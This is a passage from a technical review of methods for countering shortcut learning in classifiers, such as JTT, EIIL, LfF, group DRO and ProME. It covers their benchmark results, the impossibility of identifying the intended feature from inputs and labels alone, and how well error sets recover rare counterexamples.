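Suppose that, for the 1,000 pictures in the JTT example, the reference model uses only the background and gives the label that the background suggests a probability of 95%. Increasing $w$ makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss on each aligned picture at a rate of 0.147 and raises it on each conflicting picture at a rate of 2.80. Over the whole dataset the two effects cancel, since $950 \times 0.147$ and $50 \times 2.80$ are both about 140. They also roughly cancel in any random half of the data.

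The slopes are steepest when all 950 aligned pictures are in one environment and all 50 conflicting pictures are in the other, because then nothing cancels. JTT makes the same division with its error set. Creager and colleagues prove a version of the result for two-valued features and point out the connection to JTT.

The second stage can be any method that uses environments. With group DRO, the 50 conflicting pictures form their own group, and the background rule misclassifies every picture in it. With IRM, the environments stay fixed and training minimises the slope as a penalty.

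Creager and colleagues used IRM for the two-colour version of Coloured MNIST, where colour matched the label on 85% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. ERM reached 86.3% accuracy in training and 13.8% in testing, and EIIL raised test accuracy to 68.4%. Because a quarter of the labels are wrong, a digit classifier can reach at most about 75%. A network trained on greyscale images scored 72.6%.

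EIIL even did slightly better than IRM, which scored 65.5% with the environments supplied with the dataset. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one of those environments and 90% in the other, a fairly weak contrast. EIIL aims for a division in which colour always matches the label in one environment and never does in the other.

The same test showed that LfF can overcorrect. With $q = 0.7$, it scored 90.0% on the test images, well above what a model could achieve from the digits alone. Its training accuracy was only 15.0%, so it had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested. This gave high test accuracy because the relationship between colour and label is reversed in the test set.

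On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues trained the reference model for one pass through the data and used group DRO in the second stage. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 96.9%. Reference models trained longer worked less well, probably because they relied less on the background.

### Different baselines for JTT and EIIL

JTT's 86.7% on Waterbirds and EIIL's 78.7% are not directly comparable, because the two papers started from different baselines. For JTT, Liu and colleagues chose the settings and stopping point of their ERM model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels, and the model scored 72.6%. For EIIL, Creager and colleagues used settings from Sagawa and colleagues and trained for 300 epochs without early stopping. Their ERM model scored 60.3%, close to the 60.0% in the original Waterbirds experiments.

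The papers also use different group DRO figures as ceilings. Liu and colleagues used the 91.4% from the wider search with the extra term for small groups. Creager and colleagues report 84.6%, which Sagawa and colleagues achieved with the strong penalty alone.

| | ERM | Method | Group DRO | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT on Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% | 75% |
| EIIL on Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% | 76% |

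EIIL and JTT perform about equally well by this measure, which is consistent with their looking for nearly the same division of the data. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) later reported 87.3% for EIIL on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, both within one point of JTT.

CivilComments is weaker evidence for either method, because the improvement there probably has little to do with finding exceptions to a shortcut. EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, but the reference model selected by tuning gave every comment the same label. Its mistakes were all the comments in the other class, so the second stage amounted to group DRO with toxic and non-toxic comments as the groups. JTT's error set was similar, with few non-toxic comments. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in it as in the training data, whichever demographic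 group they mentioned. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

### What later methods changed

EIIL needs a reference model that relies heavily on the shortcut, and a developer can't easily tell whether they have one. In *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023) try to avoid needing one by inferring the environments and training the final model together. Their inference network has a separate output for each environment, and each example goes to the environment whose output predicts its label best. One part of the loss makes the environments differ more. Another penalises a division that merely repeats the labels, as happened to EIIL on CivilComments. A third keeps the final model's loss similar across environments, so that the division doesn't follow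 the intended feature.

Other methods use group labels instead of inferring the groups. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, observe that an ERM network often extracts the information it needs about the bird, even though its final layer relies too much on the background. They train the whole network on one part of the data without group labels, then use group DRO to retrain only the last layer on a second part with group labels. The second part must be new to the network. In their pictures of the network's internal features, the rare groups were easier to tell apart in unseen examples than in training examples, which the network may have memorised. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method from the same time, also retrains the last layer, using held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group.

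Later methods refine the use of a first model's mistakes. Correct-n-Contrast (CnC) uses them to choose pictures for contrastive training, which teaches a network to treat certain pictures as similar. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and collects each network's confident mistakes on the other half. Neither network can memorise pictures it never trained on, so their mistakes remain informative for longer.

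Garg and colleagues use the mistakes to split the classifier's outputs. Their network starts with one output per class. After a round of training, correctly classified examples go to an "easy" branch of their class and the others go to a "hard" branch, and these branches become the labels for the next round. On Waterbirds, this tends to separate landbirds on land from landbirds on water. A final prediction therefore gives a class and also indicates whether the picture resembles the typical cases or the exceptions. The method uses no group labels, even to decide when to stop splitting. It bases that decision on the lowest accuracy among the groups it has inferred.

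*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines environment inference with last-layer retraining. It computes the average internal representation of each class, then measures each training picture's margin, which is how much closer the picture is to its own class's average than to the other's. The half of the pictures with the smaller margins becomes one environment and the other half becomes the second. This split concentrates counterexamples much less than an error set does. On Waterbirds, even a perfect ranking would leave the low-margin half with only 10% counterexamples. After invariant training across the two halves, ProME retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network on validation data with group labels and keeps the best one.

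One of their controlled comparisons raises doubts about how much the inferred environments contribute. Taking the margins from the network being trained, rather than from a separate reference model, produced better environments and raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 69.0% to 78.9%. But after they retrained the last layer using true group labels, both versions scored about 90%.

### Results as of 2026

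The most useful way to compare the methods is by the group labels they need. The table combines published worst-group accuracies from Wang and colleagues, Garg and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *SAGE* (2026). *SAGE* also sorts earlier methods by their use of group labels. ExMap clusters heat maps that show which parts of a picture influenced a network's output.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Reported by |
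|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% | Liu and colleagues |
| ProME | Validation, also to fit the last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| DFR | Validation, also to fit the last layer | 92.9% | 88.3% | *SAGE* |
| CnC | Validation, for tuning | 88.5% | 88.8% | *SAGE* |
| JTT | Validation, for tuning | 86.7% | 81.1% | Liu and colleagues |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | Garg and colleagues |
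| Classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | Garg and colleagues |
| ERM | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | Garg and colleagues |

Several methods beat group DRO on Waterbirds with far fewer group labels, and ExMap does so with none, so group DRO is not the upper bound that Liu and colleagues took it to be. On CelebA, methods without group labels still trail it by at least about three points. The largest recent gain is on CivilComments, where ProME reached 78.7%, against 72.2% for the best earlier method it was compared with.

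Small differences in the table mean little. Wang and colleagues warn that such figures come from papers with different protocols, and even plain ERM ranges from 60.0% to 72.6% on Waterbirds depending on who trained it. Creager and colleagues cite a large study of image classification in which no invariant learning method consistently beat ERM on data from new sources once every method was tuned equally carefully.

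*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) ran group DRO with group labels that another program had inferred. On some datasets, group DRO performed better with these labels than with the true ones. The study interprets this as a sign of instability rather than success, because its validation sets contained only two examples from each rare group.

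The usual benchmarks test the effect of wrong labels only lightly. A first model also tends to misclassify mislabeled pictures, so they end up in the error set, and JTT with $\lambda = 100$ counts each of them a hundred times. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a harsher test, in which up to 60% of the labels in the rare groups are wrong and all other labels are left unchanged. At 60%, most of the conflict cases in those groups have labels that agree with the shortcut.

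## Why counterexamples alone do not show which feature is the shortcut

Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are conflict cases whichever feature the designers meant the label to follow. They count as counterexamples only because the label is supposed to follow the bird, and the pictures and labels don't contain that fact. It has to come from elsewhere. In JTT, LfF and EIIL, it comes partly from an assumption about what a first model learns and, in most published results, partly from a small set of group labels.

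### Two explanations of the same data

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a distribution modelled on Coloured MNIST. Each example has two binary features, the shape of a digit and its colour. Shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%. In 10,000 examples, the counts are as follows.

| Shape matches the label | Colour matches the label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
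| Yes | Yes | 6,375 |
| Yes | No | 1,125 |
| No | Yes | 2,125 |
| No | No | 375 |

At least two processes could have produced these counts. Both mix data from two equally large environments, so nobody can tell which environment each example came from.

In the shape story, the shape determines the label, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random. Each digit then gets a colour that matches its label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the colour story, the colour determines the label, but 15% of the labels are flipped. The shape matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

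| Match with the label | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape story: shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape story: colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour story: shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour story: colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Anyone who knows the environments can see which feature has a stable relationship with the label. Lin and colleagues call this the invariant feature, and here it is the intended feature. The mixed data alone can't identify it, because the last column, which describes those data, is the same in both stories.

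Which examples count as counterexamples also depends on which feature is the shortcut. If colour is the shortcut, the counterexamples are the 1,125 examples where only the shape matches the label, so α is 11.25%. If shape is the shortcut, they are the 2,125 examples where only the colour matches, and α is 21.25%. There are many counterexamples in both cases, but the developer can't tell which examples they are.

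Splitting the mixed data doesn't help, because the result depends on how the developer splits it. Suppose the developer puts the examples where colour matches the label in one part and the rest in another. Shape then matches the label in exactly 75% of each part, so shape looks stable. If the developer instead splits by whether shape matches the label, colour matches the label in exactly 85% of each part, so colour looks stable. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that an algorithm that can assign each example to any part based on its input and label, as EIIL does, can also find a split that makes the intended feature look unstable.

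### The general result

Lin and colleagues prove that the example generalizes. For any such mixture of environments, a different process could have produced exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels, but with different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original process.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. Let $X_v$ be the invariant feature, $X_s$ the spurious one and $Y$ the label. The new process first draws $X_s$, then draws a label with the probabilities that go with that value of $X_s$ in the data, and finally draws $X_v$ to go with both:

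$$P(X_s)\;P(Y\mid X_s)\;P(X_v\mid Y, X_s) = P(X_v, X_s, Y)$$

The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any ordering of the variables. More data from the same mixture would not remove the ambiguity, because the two processes produce the same distribution.

In the swapped process for Waterbirds, the background determines the label with 5% errors, and somebody then chooses a bird to fit each label. People reject this account because they know how Sagawa and colleagues made the dataset and what "waterbird" means. A learning algorithm has neither piece of information unless somebody supplies it. The theorem shows that no method can identify the intended feature from inputs and labels alone in every case. It does not imply that the two processes are equally plausible, and a method could still be right in the cases people care about.

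Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, prove a similar result for graph data, such as molecules. They propose two assumptions to avoid it. The shortcut must vary between environments, and the same feature must be more strongly correlated with the label in all of them. They write that the second assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues. As stated, it doesn't seem to, because colour is more strongly correlated with the label in every environment of both stories.

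The paper's own method, GALA, did well on synthetic graphs whether the shortcut or the intended feature was stronger. With strengths of 0.7 for the intended feature and 0.9 for the shortcut, it reached 72.5%, against 42.7% for ERM and 39.7% for EIIL. However, none of the four synthetic datasets has a counterpart with the two strengths swapped, so the experiments don't make the comparison that the impossibility result is about.

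### What a counterexample rules out

If one of the 56 waterbirds on land is labeled correctly, its picture disproves the rule "the label always matches the background", and a model that always follows this rule will misclassify the picture.

The picture does not show that the kind of bird will still reliably predict the label in new data. It doesn't even show that the bird explains the label in this picture, since any other feature that agrees with the label there could explain it equally well.

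With noisy labels, a single example rules out still less. In the table of 10,000 examples, 1,500 contradict the rule "the label equals the colour" and 2,500 contradict "the label equals the shape". Choosing the rule with fewer exceptions would select colour, which is right only in the colour story.

### The same method on both stories

Lin and colleagues tested this with images. They used ordinary Coloured MNIST, where shape is the intended feature and colour is the shortcut, and built a variant called MCOLOR, where these roles are reversed. In each test set, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time. A classifier that uses only shape should score 75% on Coloured MNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while one that uses only colour should score 10% on Coloured MNIST and 85% on MCOLOR.

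| Method | Knows the environments | Coloured MNIST (shape intended) | MCOLOR (colour intended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL learned the intended feature in Coloured MNIST, where it is shape, but discarded it in the other dataset, where it is colour. The two training sets have the same statistics, so EIIL could not distinguish them. In both, an ordinary first model learns colour, EIIL treats colour as the shortcut, and the second model learns shape. ERM and LfF mostly relied on colour in both datasets, so they failed on Coloured MNIST. IRM, which used the environment labels, did well on both.

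No adjustment to EIIL could make it succeed on both tests without further information. A classifier that gives the obvious answer when shape and colour agree must still follow one or the other when they conflict. If it followed shape in slightly more than half of the conflicts, it would score about 45% on each test, and any other proportion would lower one of the two scores.

### The premise about the first model

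EIIL works when its reference model relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested this on Coloured MNIST by varying the share of flipped labels while keeping colour matched to the label in 85% of training examples. When a quarter of the labels were flipped, shape matched only 75% of the labels, so ERM learned colour. When fewer than 15% were flipped, shape was the better predictor and ERM tended to learn it instead.

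When more than 20% of the labels were flipped, EIIL matched or beat IRM, which was given the environment labels. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed. When a hand-coded classifier that used only colour replaced the reference model, EIIL did well at every noise level.

EIIL fails at 5% noise, even though 14.25% of the training examples are counterexamples to the colour rule, compared with 11.25% at 25% noise. A shortage of counterexamples therefore can't explain the failure. EIIL fails because, at low noise, its first model no longer misclassifies the counterexamples.

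Lin and colleagues found the same reversal in synthetic data where the shortcut's reliability changed over time. The shortcut matched the label in 99.9% of examples from the first half of the period and 70% from the second, or about 85% overall. When the intended feature matched the label in 80% of examples, EIIL raised accuracy in the worst test environment from ERM's 25.8% to 49.2%. When it matched in 90% of examples, EIIL lowered that accuracy from ERM's 57.3% to 16.8%.

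JTT and LfF depend on the same premise, because a first model that has learned the bird no longer singles out the pictures with a misleading background. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires knowing either the shortcut or a model that extracts it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a second network on CelebA for a single pass and also explicitly assumes that this network classifies the aligned pictures correctly and misclassifies the conflicting ones.

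### Group labels in the validation set

Published results for these methods usually benefit from group labels as well as counterexamples. JTT requires a developer to choose when to stop training the first model, how much to upweight the error set and how strongly to penalise large parameters. Liu and colleagues chose these settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a separate collection of pictures whose groups they knew. They also report results for settings chosen to maximise average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

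| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

Without the group labels, JTT's worst-group test accuracy falls by 24.2 percentage points on Waterbirds and by half on CelebA. On both datasets, this puts it below the ERM model that Liu and colleagues tuned with group labels, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA on the same measure. Much of JTT's advantage therefore depends on someone having identified the background in Waterbirds, or the person's gender in CelebA, as the attribute to watch.

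In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) explain why average accuracy is a poor guide. Validation data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same spurious correlation, so a model that uses the shortcut also scores well on them. Early stopping can add to the problem. As a network stops using the shortcut, its accuracy rises on the conflict cases but temporarily falls on the much more common aligned pictures. This lowers the average, and a developer who stops training then keeps the more biased model.

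The "Price of Unawareness" measures how much worst-group accuracy a method loses when its settings are chosen without group labels. It is the method's best worst-group accuracy across all the settings tried, divided by its worst-group accuracy with the settings that maximise average validation accuracy. A value of 1 means that there was no loss. In tests on Waterbirds, the versions of JTT and LfF chosen by average accuracy were no less biased than ordinary ERM. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that many methods of this kind do worse than ERM on CelebA when they lack validation group labels.

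JTT needs few labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set to a tenth of its size, 119 pictures, JTT still reached 86.9%. With half of those pictures, it reached 76.0%. Labelling therefore takes little work once a developer knows what to label. That is harder to know because, as Liu and colleagues note, the developer must already be aware of the spurious correlation to define the groups.

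Some researchers have tried to do without these labels. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, first train a network on the images without labels, then fit a simple linear classifier on top. They use its predictions in place of the missing shortcut labels, both to train the final model and to choose its settings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues train a first model and record each image's loss throughout training. They then divide each class into two clusters by these loss histories and repeat images from the smaller cluster until both are the same size, which leaves no settings to tune. Without group labels, both methods depend more on the assumption that a simple or early model reveals the shortcut.

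### How often the premise holds

Defenders of these methods can reply that the premise tends to hold whenever the shortcut causes a problem. In the coloured-digit experiments of Nam and colleagues, the counterexamples failed to stand out only when the shortcut was harder to learn than the intended feature, and in that case the ordinary network hardly needed correcting.

Later experiments with coloured digits gave similar results. In *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), ordinary models recognised the digit when its correlation with colour was weak enough, but their accuracy fell to 10% when the correlation was 0.999. The paper concludes that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier to learn and strongly correlated with the label. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) likewise assumes that a model becomes biased only when the spurious feature is the stronger one.

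LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) also give the reply some theoretical support in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They study a small neural network whose intended feature is whether two input values differ, and neither value is informative alone. The shortcut is a third value that usually agrees with the label. They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. If counterexamples become rare enough as the inputs grow longer, the network ends up with almost perfect accuracy on aligned examples and almost zero accuracy on conflicting ones, even when there is enough data to learn the intended feature if the shortcut were absent. The proof covers one simple shortcut and one harder feature, so it supports the premise only for that kind of contrast.

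The reply is strongest for a developer who already knows that the ordinary model relies on a shortcut. Applying the correction is risky for anyone else. On MCOLOR, the ordinary model had learned the intended feature and scored 80.1%, but EIIL reduced the score to 17.8%.

Results on data without a planted shortcut are also mixed. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built before 1950 and tested them on newer houses, where EIIL's average squared error was about twice ERM's (0.96 against 0.48). They also trained models to recognise types of land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them on African locations, where EIIL raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.8%. They conjecture that EIIL's first model had picked up the spurious features in the satellite data, but they could offer this explanation only after seeing the test results.

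## How well counterexamples are recovered as they become rare

Even when the first model relies on the shortcut, the pictures it misclassifies leave out some counterexamples and include many ordinary pictures. Both problems do more harm when counterexamples are rare.

Three measures describe how well an error set $E$ captures a group $G$. Recall is the share of the group that is in the error set. Precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the group. Enrichment compares how common the group is in the error set and in the whole training set of $n$ examples:

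$$\text{recall}=\frac{|E\cap G|}{|G|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|E\cap G|}{|E|},\qquad \text{enrichment}=\frac{\text{precision}}{|G|/n}$$

Liu and colleagues measured these for JTT, taking $G$ to be the worst group, the one on which their ERM model had the lowest test accuracy. The last column of the table, derived from the others, gives the false-alarm rate, which is the share of examples outside $G$ that are in the error set.

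| Dataset | Worst group's share of the data | Recall | Precision | Enrichment | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | 15.9 | 4.5% |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | 10.4 | 8% |
| Sentence pairs | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | 2.2 | 30% |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | 8.6 | 10% |

JTT's recall of counterexamples is high, but at least four fifths of the examples it upweights come from other groups. On the sentence pairs, its error set contains nearly a third of the training data.

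### What is in the Waterbirds error set

The worst group in Waterbirds, waterbirds on land, is only one of the dataset's two groups of counterexamples. Multiplying each group's enrichment by its share of the training data gives that group's share of the error set. The counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Group | Training pictures | Enrichment | Share of the error set | Pictures in the error set |
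|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 15.92 | 19% | 49 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.97 | 27% | 70 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2.40 | 53% | 140 |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.02 | 1% | 4 |

Just over half of the error set is waterbirds on water, for which the background predicts the correct label, so precision for the two counterexample groups together is only about 45%. Recall for these groups is about 50%, because the error set misses most of the landbirds on water.

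JTT still works because counting each of these pictures 100 times removes most of the background's value as a predictor. Waterbirds then make up about 68% of the pictures with a water background and 56% of those with a land background, compared with 85% and 1.6% in the original data.

Liu and colleagues tried upweighting all the true counterexamples and only those. Worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. This fits their suggestion that the waterbirds on water help by offsetting the rarity of the waterbird label.

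Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, searched for the same counterexamples with a fully trained network, which no longer misclassifies them. If the network has memorised these pictures individually, slightly altering them should change its predictions. Kumar blurred every training picture and flagged those whose predicted label changed. Of the 462 flagged pictures, 169 were counterexamples, giving a recall of 70.4% and a precision of 36.6%. In a single run on one dataset, rebalancing the data with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

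Kumar considers the 293 false alarms fairly harmless because upweighting an ordinary picture does little damage. That is plausible when 5% of the pictures are counterexamples, but less so when counterexamples are much rarer.

### Base rates and label noise

If a detector has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, and the examples it is looking for make up a share $\alpha$ of the data, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\alpha r}{\alpha r+(1-\alpha)f}$$

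The second column of the next table applies JTT's figures for waterbirds on land, $r = 87.5\%$ and $f = 4.5\%$, to smaller shares of counterexamples. This is only an illustration, because either rate could change as counterexamples become rarer. The third column, explained below, shows how much even a very good detector would be limited if 1% of labels were wrong.

| Share of the data | Precision at JTT's rates | Ceiling with 1% wrong labels |
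|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 19% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1% |

If a million pictures included 100 counterexamples, the error set would contain about 88 of them and 45,000 other pictures. Enrichment would not reveal the problem, because it would rise slightly, from 16 to 19.

With precision this low, upweighting can't neutralise the shortcut. If the false alarms are all pictures where the shortcut gives the correct label, then at a counterexample share of 0.1% the shortcut would still match the label on 98% of the error set. A rule that used only the background would therefore remain very accurate however large the upweighting factor.

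The ceiling in the third column comes from mislabelled pictures, most of which a background-only model gets wrong just as it does the real counterexamples. If a share $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, a detector that flags exactly these two kinds of picture has a precision of roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\eta}$$

Making the reference model more biased doesn't raise this ceiling. If labelling errors are ten times as common as counterexamples, only about one in eleven flagged examples is a real counterexample.

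*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* tests the effect of wrong labels by flipping 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, which puts the ceiling at about a third. Worst-group accuracy fell from 88.3% to 58.7% for AFR, which upweights high-loss examples while retraining the last layer. It also fell for Group DRO, from 90.6% to 72.9%, even though that method is given group labels and doesn't have to find the groups.

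The paper's own method, POTER, fell only from 90.9% to 89.4%. It gives more weight to training pictures that resemble validation pictures from the rare groups, without using the loss. The ceiling therefore limits detectors that rely on a model's mistakes, and a small set of group labels can make it possible to avoid it.

### A more biased first model

The base-rate calculation omits an opposing effect. The first model learns about the intended feature partly from the counterexamples, so when they are rarer, it should rely more on the shortcut and misclassify a larger share of them.

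Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, tested this with LfF on data with 1% counterexamples. They removed some of the known counterexamples from the biased network's training set, while the second network still trained on everything. Removing four fifths of them raised the second network's accuracy from 58.5% to 81.6% on coloured digits, and from 53.1% to 79.2% on photographs of dogs and cats in which the animal's colour was the shortcut.

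When they also removed four fifths of the aligned pictures, the two figures fell back to 63.2% and 60.8%. They conclude that the biased network needs plenty of aligned pictures to learn the shortcut. The second removal also brought the counterexamples back to 1% of the biased network's data, which may explain part of the drop.

BiasEnsemble does this filtering without labels marking which pictures are counterexamples. It briefly trains five biased networks from different random starting points. A network flags a picture if it gives the correct label a probability below 99%, and the method drops every picture that at least three networks flag. It then trains a new biased network on the rest.

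On coloured digits, the filter removed 98.6% of the counterexamples and 0.04% of the other images, which implies a precision of about 96%. On face photographs, where the label was age and the shortcut was gender, it removed about 76% of the counterexamples and 8% of the other images, so its precision was only about 9%.

BiasEnsemble can tolerate this low precision because each false alarm only removes one of many aligned pictures from the biased network's training set. Adding BiasEnsemble to LfF raised accuracy on the faces from 69.2% to 75.1% with 1% counterexamples, but only from 65.2% to 67.4% with 0.5%.

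### Finding counterexamples and learning from them

Nam and colleagues tested LfF at different counterexample rates on coloured digits and on Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each kind usually appears with its own image effect, such as fog or frost, which serves as the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on test data in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated, so a model that uses only the shortcut scores 10%.

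| Counterexample rate | Digits, ERM | Digits, LfF | Digits, group DRO | Objects, ERM | Objects, LfF | Objects, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% | 45.2% | 60.0% | 53.2% |
| 2% | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% | 30.2% | 49.4% | 40.2% |
| 1% | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 22.7% | 41.4% | 32.1% |
| 0.5% | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 31.7% | 29.3% |

Group DRO had the true shortcut labels and declined too, so a failure to find the counterexamples can't be the whole explanation.

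In *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same training method with inferred and with true counterexample labels, which makes it possible to separate the two problems. Their detector consists of two biased networks that train mainly on pictures about which both are confident. If only one is confident about a picture, that network takes a training step in the opposite direction, to forget it. The detector averages the two networks' predictions over training and flags pictures whose correct label had an average probability of 20% or less.

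The second stage, gradient alignment, balances the influence of the two kinds of picture at every training step. It multiplies the loss of the aligned pictures by

$$r_t=\frac{\sum_{\text{counterexamples}}(1-p_y)}{\gamma\sum_{\text{aligned}}(1-p_y)}$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network currently gives to the correct label and $\gamma$ is a setting between 1 and 2 in most of the experiments. Fixed weights stop working once the network has memorised the few counterexamples, because their gradients shrink and the aligned pictures take over again. Here, the weight of the aligned pictures shrinks at the same time.

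The next table shows the results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at the end of training.

| Counterexample rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, inferred labels | Accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.3% | 92.4% | 42.6% | 59.6% | 59.1% |
| 2% | 92.3% | 94.2% | 27.7% | 50.8% | 49.9% |
| 1% | 87.6% | 93.2% | 19.8% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| 0.5% | 76.0% | 94.8% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 32.8% |

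The 20-point drop in the precision column is a base-rate effect, since recall hardly changes and the implied false-alarm rate stays between 0.13% and 0.19%. The other effect was stronger on coloured digits, where recall rose from 70.0% to 92.7% as the counterexample rate fell from 5% to 0.5%, and precision stayed above 99%.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, replacing the inferred labels with the true ones made almost no difference, even when only 0.5% of the images were counterexamples. Nearly all of the decline there therefore comes from failing to learn from the counterexamples. Learning more from the aligned images, which still show the objects, recovered some of the lost accuracy. Training the network to also recognise how far an image had been rotated raised accuracy at 0.5% from 34.3% to 44.5% with inferred labels, and from 32.8% to 45.6% with true ones.

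Finding the counterexamples was a bigger problem on more realistic pictures. On a version of CelebA with 1% counterexamples, the detector had 79.1% precision and 50.0% recall. Using the true labels raised final accuracy from 87.4% to 91.8%.

Flags with high precision can still lower accuracy if recall is very low. On coloured digits with 2% counterexamples, Zhao and colleagues also took the flags from an early-stopped model, as in JTT, and set the cut-off to give high precision. The flags were 96.4% correct but covered only 2.2% of the counterexamples, or about 26 pictures. Accuracy after gradient alignment was 58.9%, compared with 73.6% for plain training. Gradient alignment gave the few flagged pictures as much influence as all the others combined, which presumably encouraged the network to memorise them.

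A few counterexamples can also share an irrelevant feature by chance. Three of them match on a given two-valued feature a quarter of the time, according to the formula in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*.

### Gradual decline or threshold

In the experiments, accuracy falls steadily as the share of counterexamples drops from 5% to 0.5%, with no obvious sudden drop. Zhao and colleagues tested even smaller shares on coloured digits, using 60,000 training images and known counterexamples.

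| Counterexamples | Share of the data | ERM | Fixed reweighting | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.3% | 32.8% | 56.0% | 68.0% |
| 60 | 0.1% | 18.3% | 27.3% | 60.0% |
| 30 | 0.05% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 53.9% |

When the number of counterexamples falls from 180 to 60, accuracy halves with fixed reweighting but drops only eight points with gradient alignment. Both methods use the same images and labels, so the sharp drop comes from the training method, not from a threshold in the number of counterexamples.

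The number of counterexamples and their share both seem to matter. Arora and Mazumder (2023), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, trained a plain network on 3,000 coloured digits, 1% of them counterexamples. There were again 30 counterexamples, but accuracy was 39.5% rather than 14.1%, probably because far fewer aligned images reinforced the shortcut. Nam and colleagues' plain network reached 50.3% with the same 1% share of a full-sized training set, or about 600 counterexamples. These comparisons are rough because the three set-ups differ in other ways.

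For finding counterexamples, a threshold appears once a method needs a minimum precision. At least half of the flags are correct only if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{f}{r+f}$$

The threshold is 4.9% at JTT's rates for waterbirds on land and about 0.16% for Zhao and colleagues' detector on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The better detector lowers the threshold by a factor of 30 in this comparison.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) derives a related condition by modelling the scores of the rare and common groups as bell curves. If the rare group's scores are at least as spread out as the common group's, the rare group is always in the majority beyond some extreme cut-off, though a finite dataset may have no examples there. If the rare group's scores are less spread out, such a cut-off exists only when the group is not too rare.

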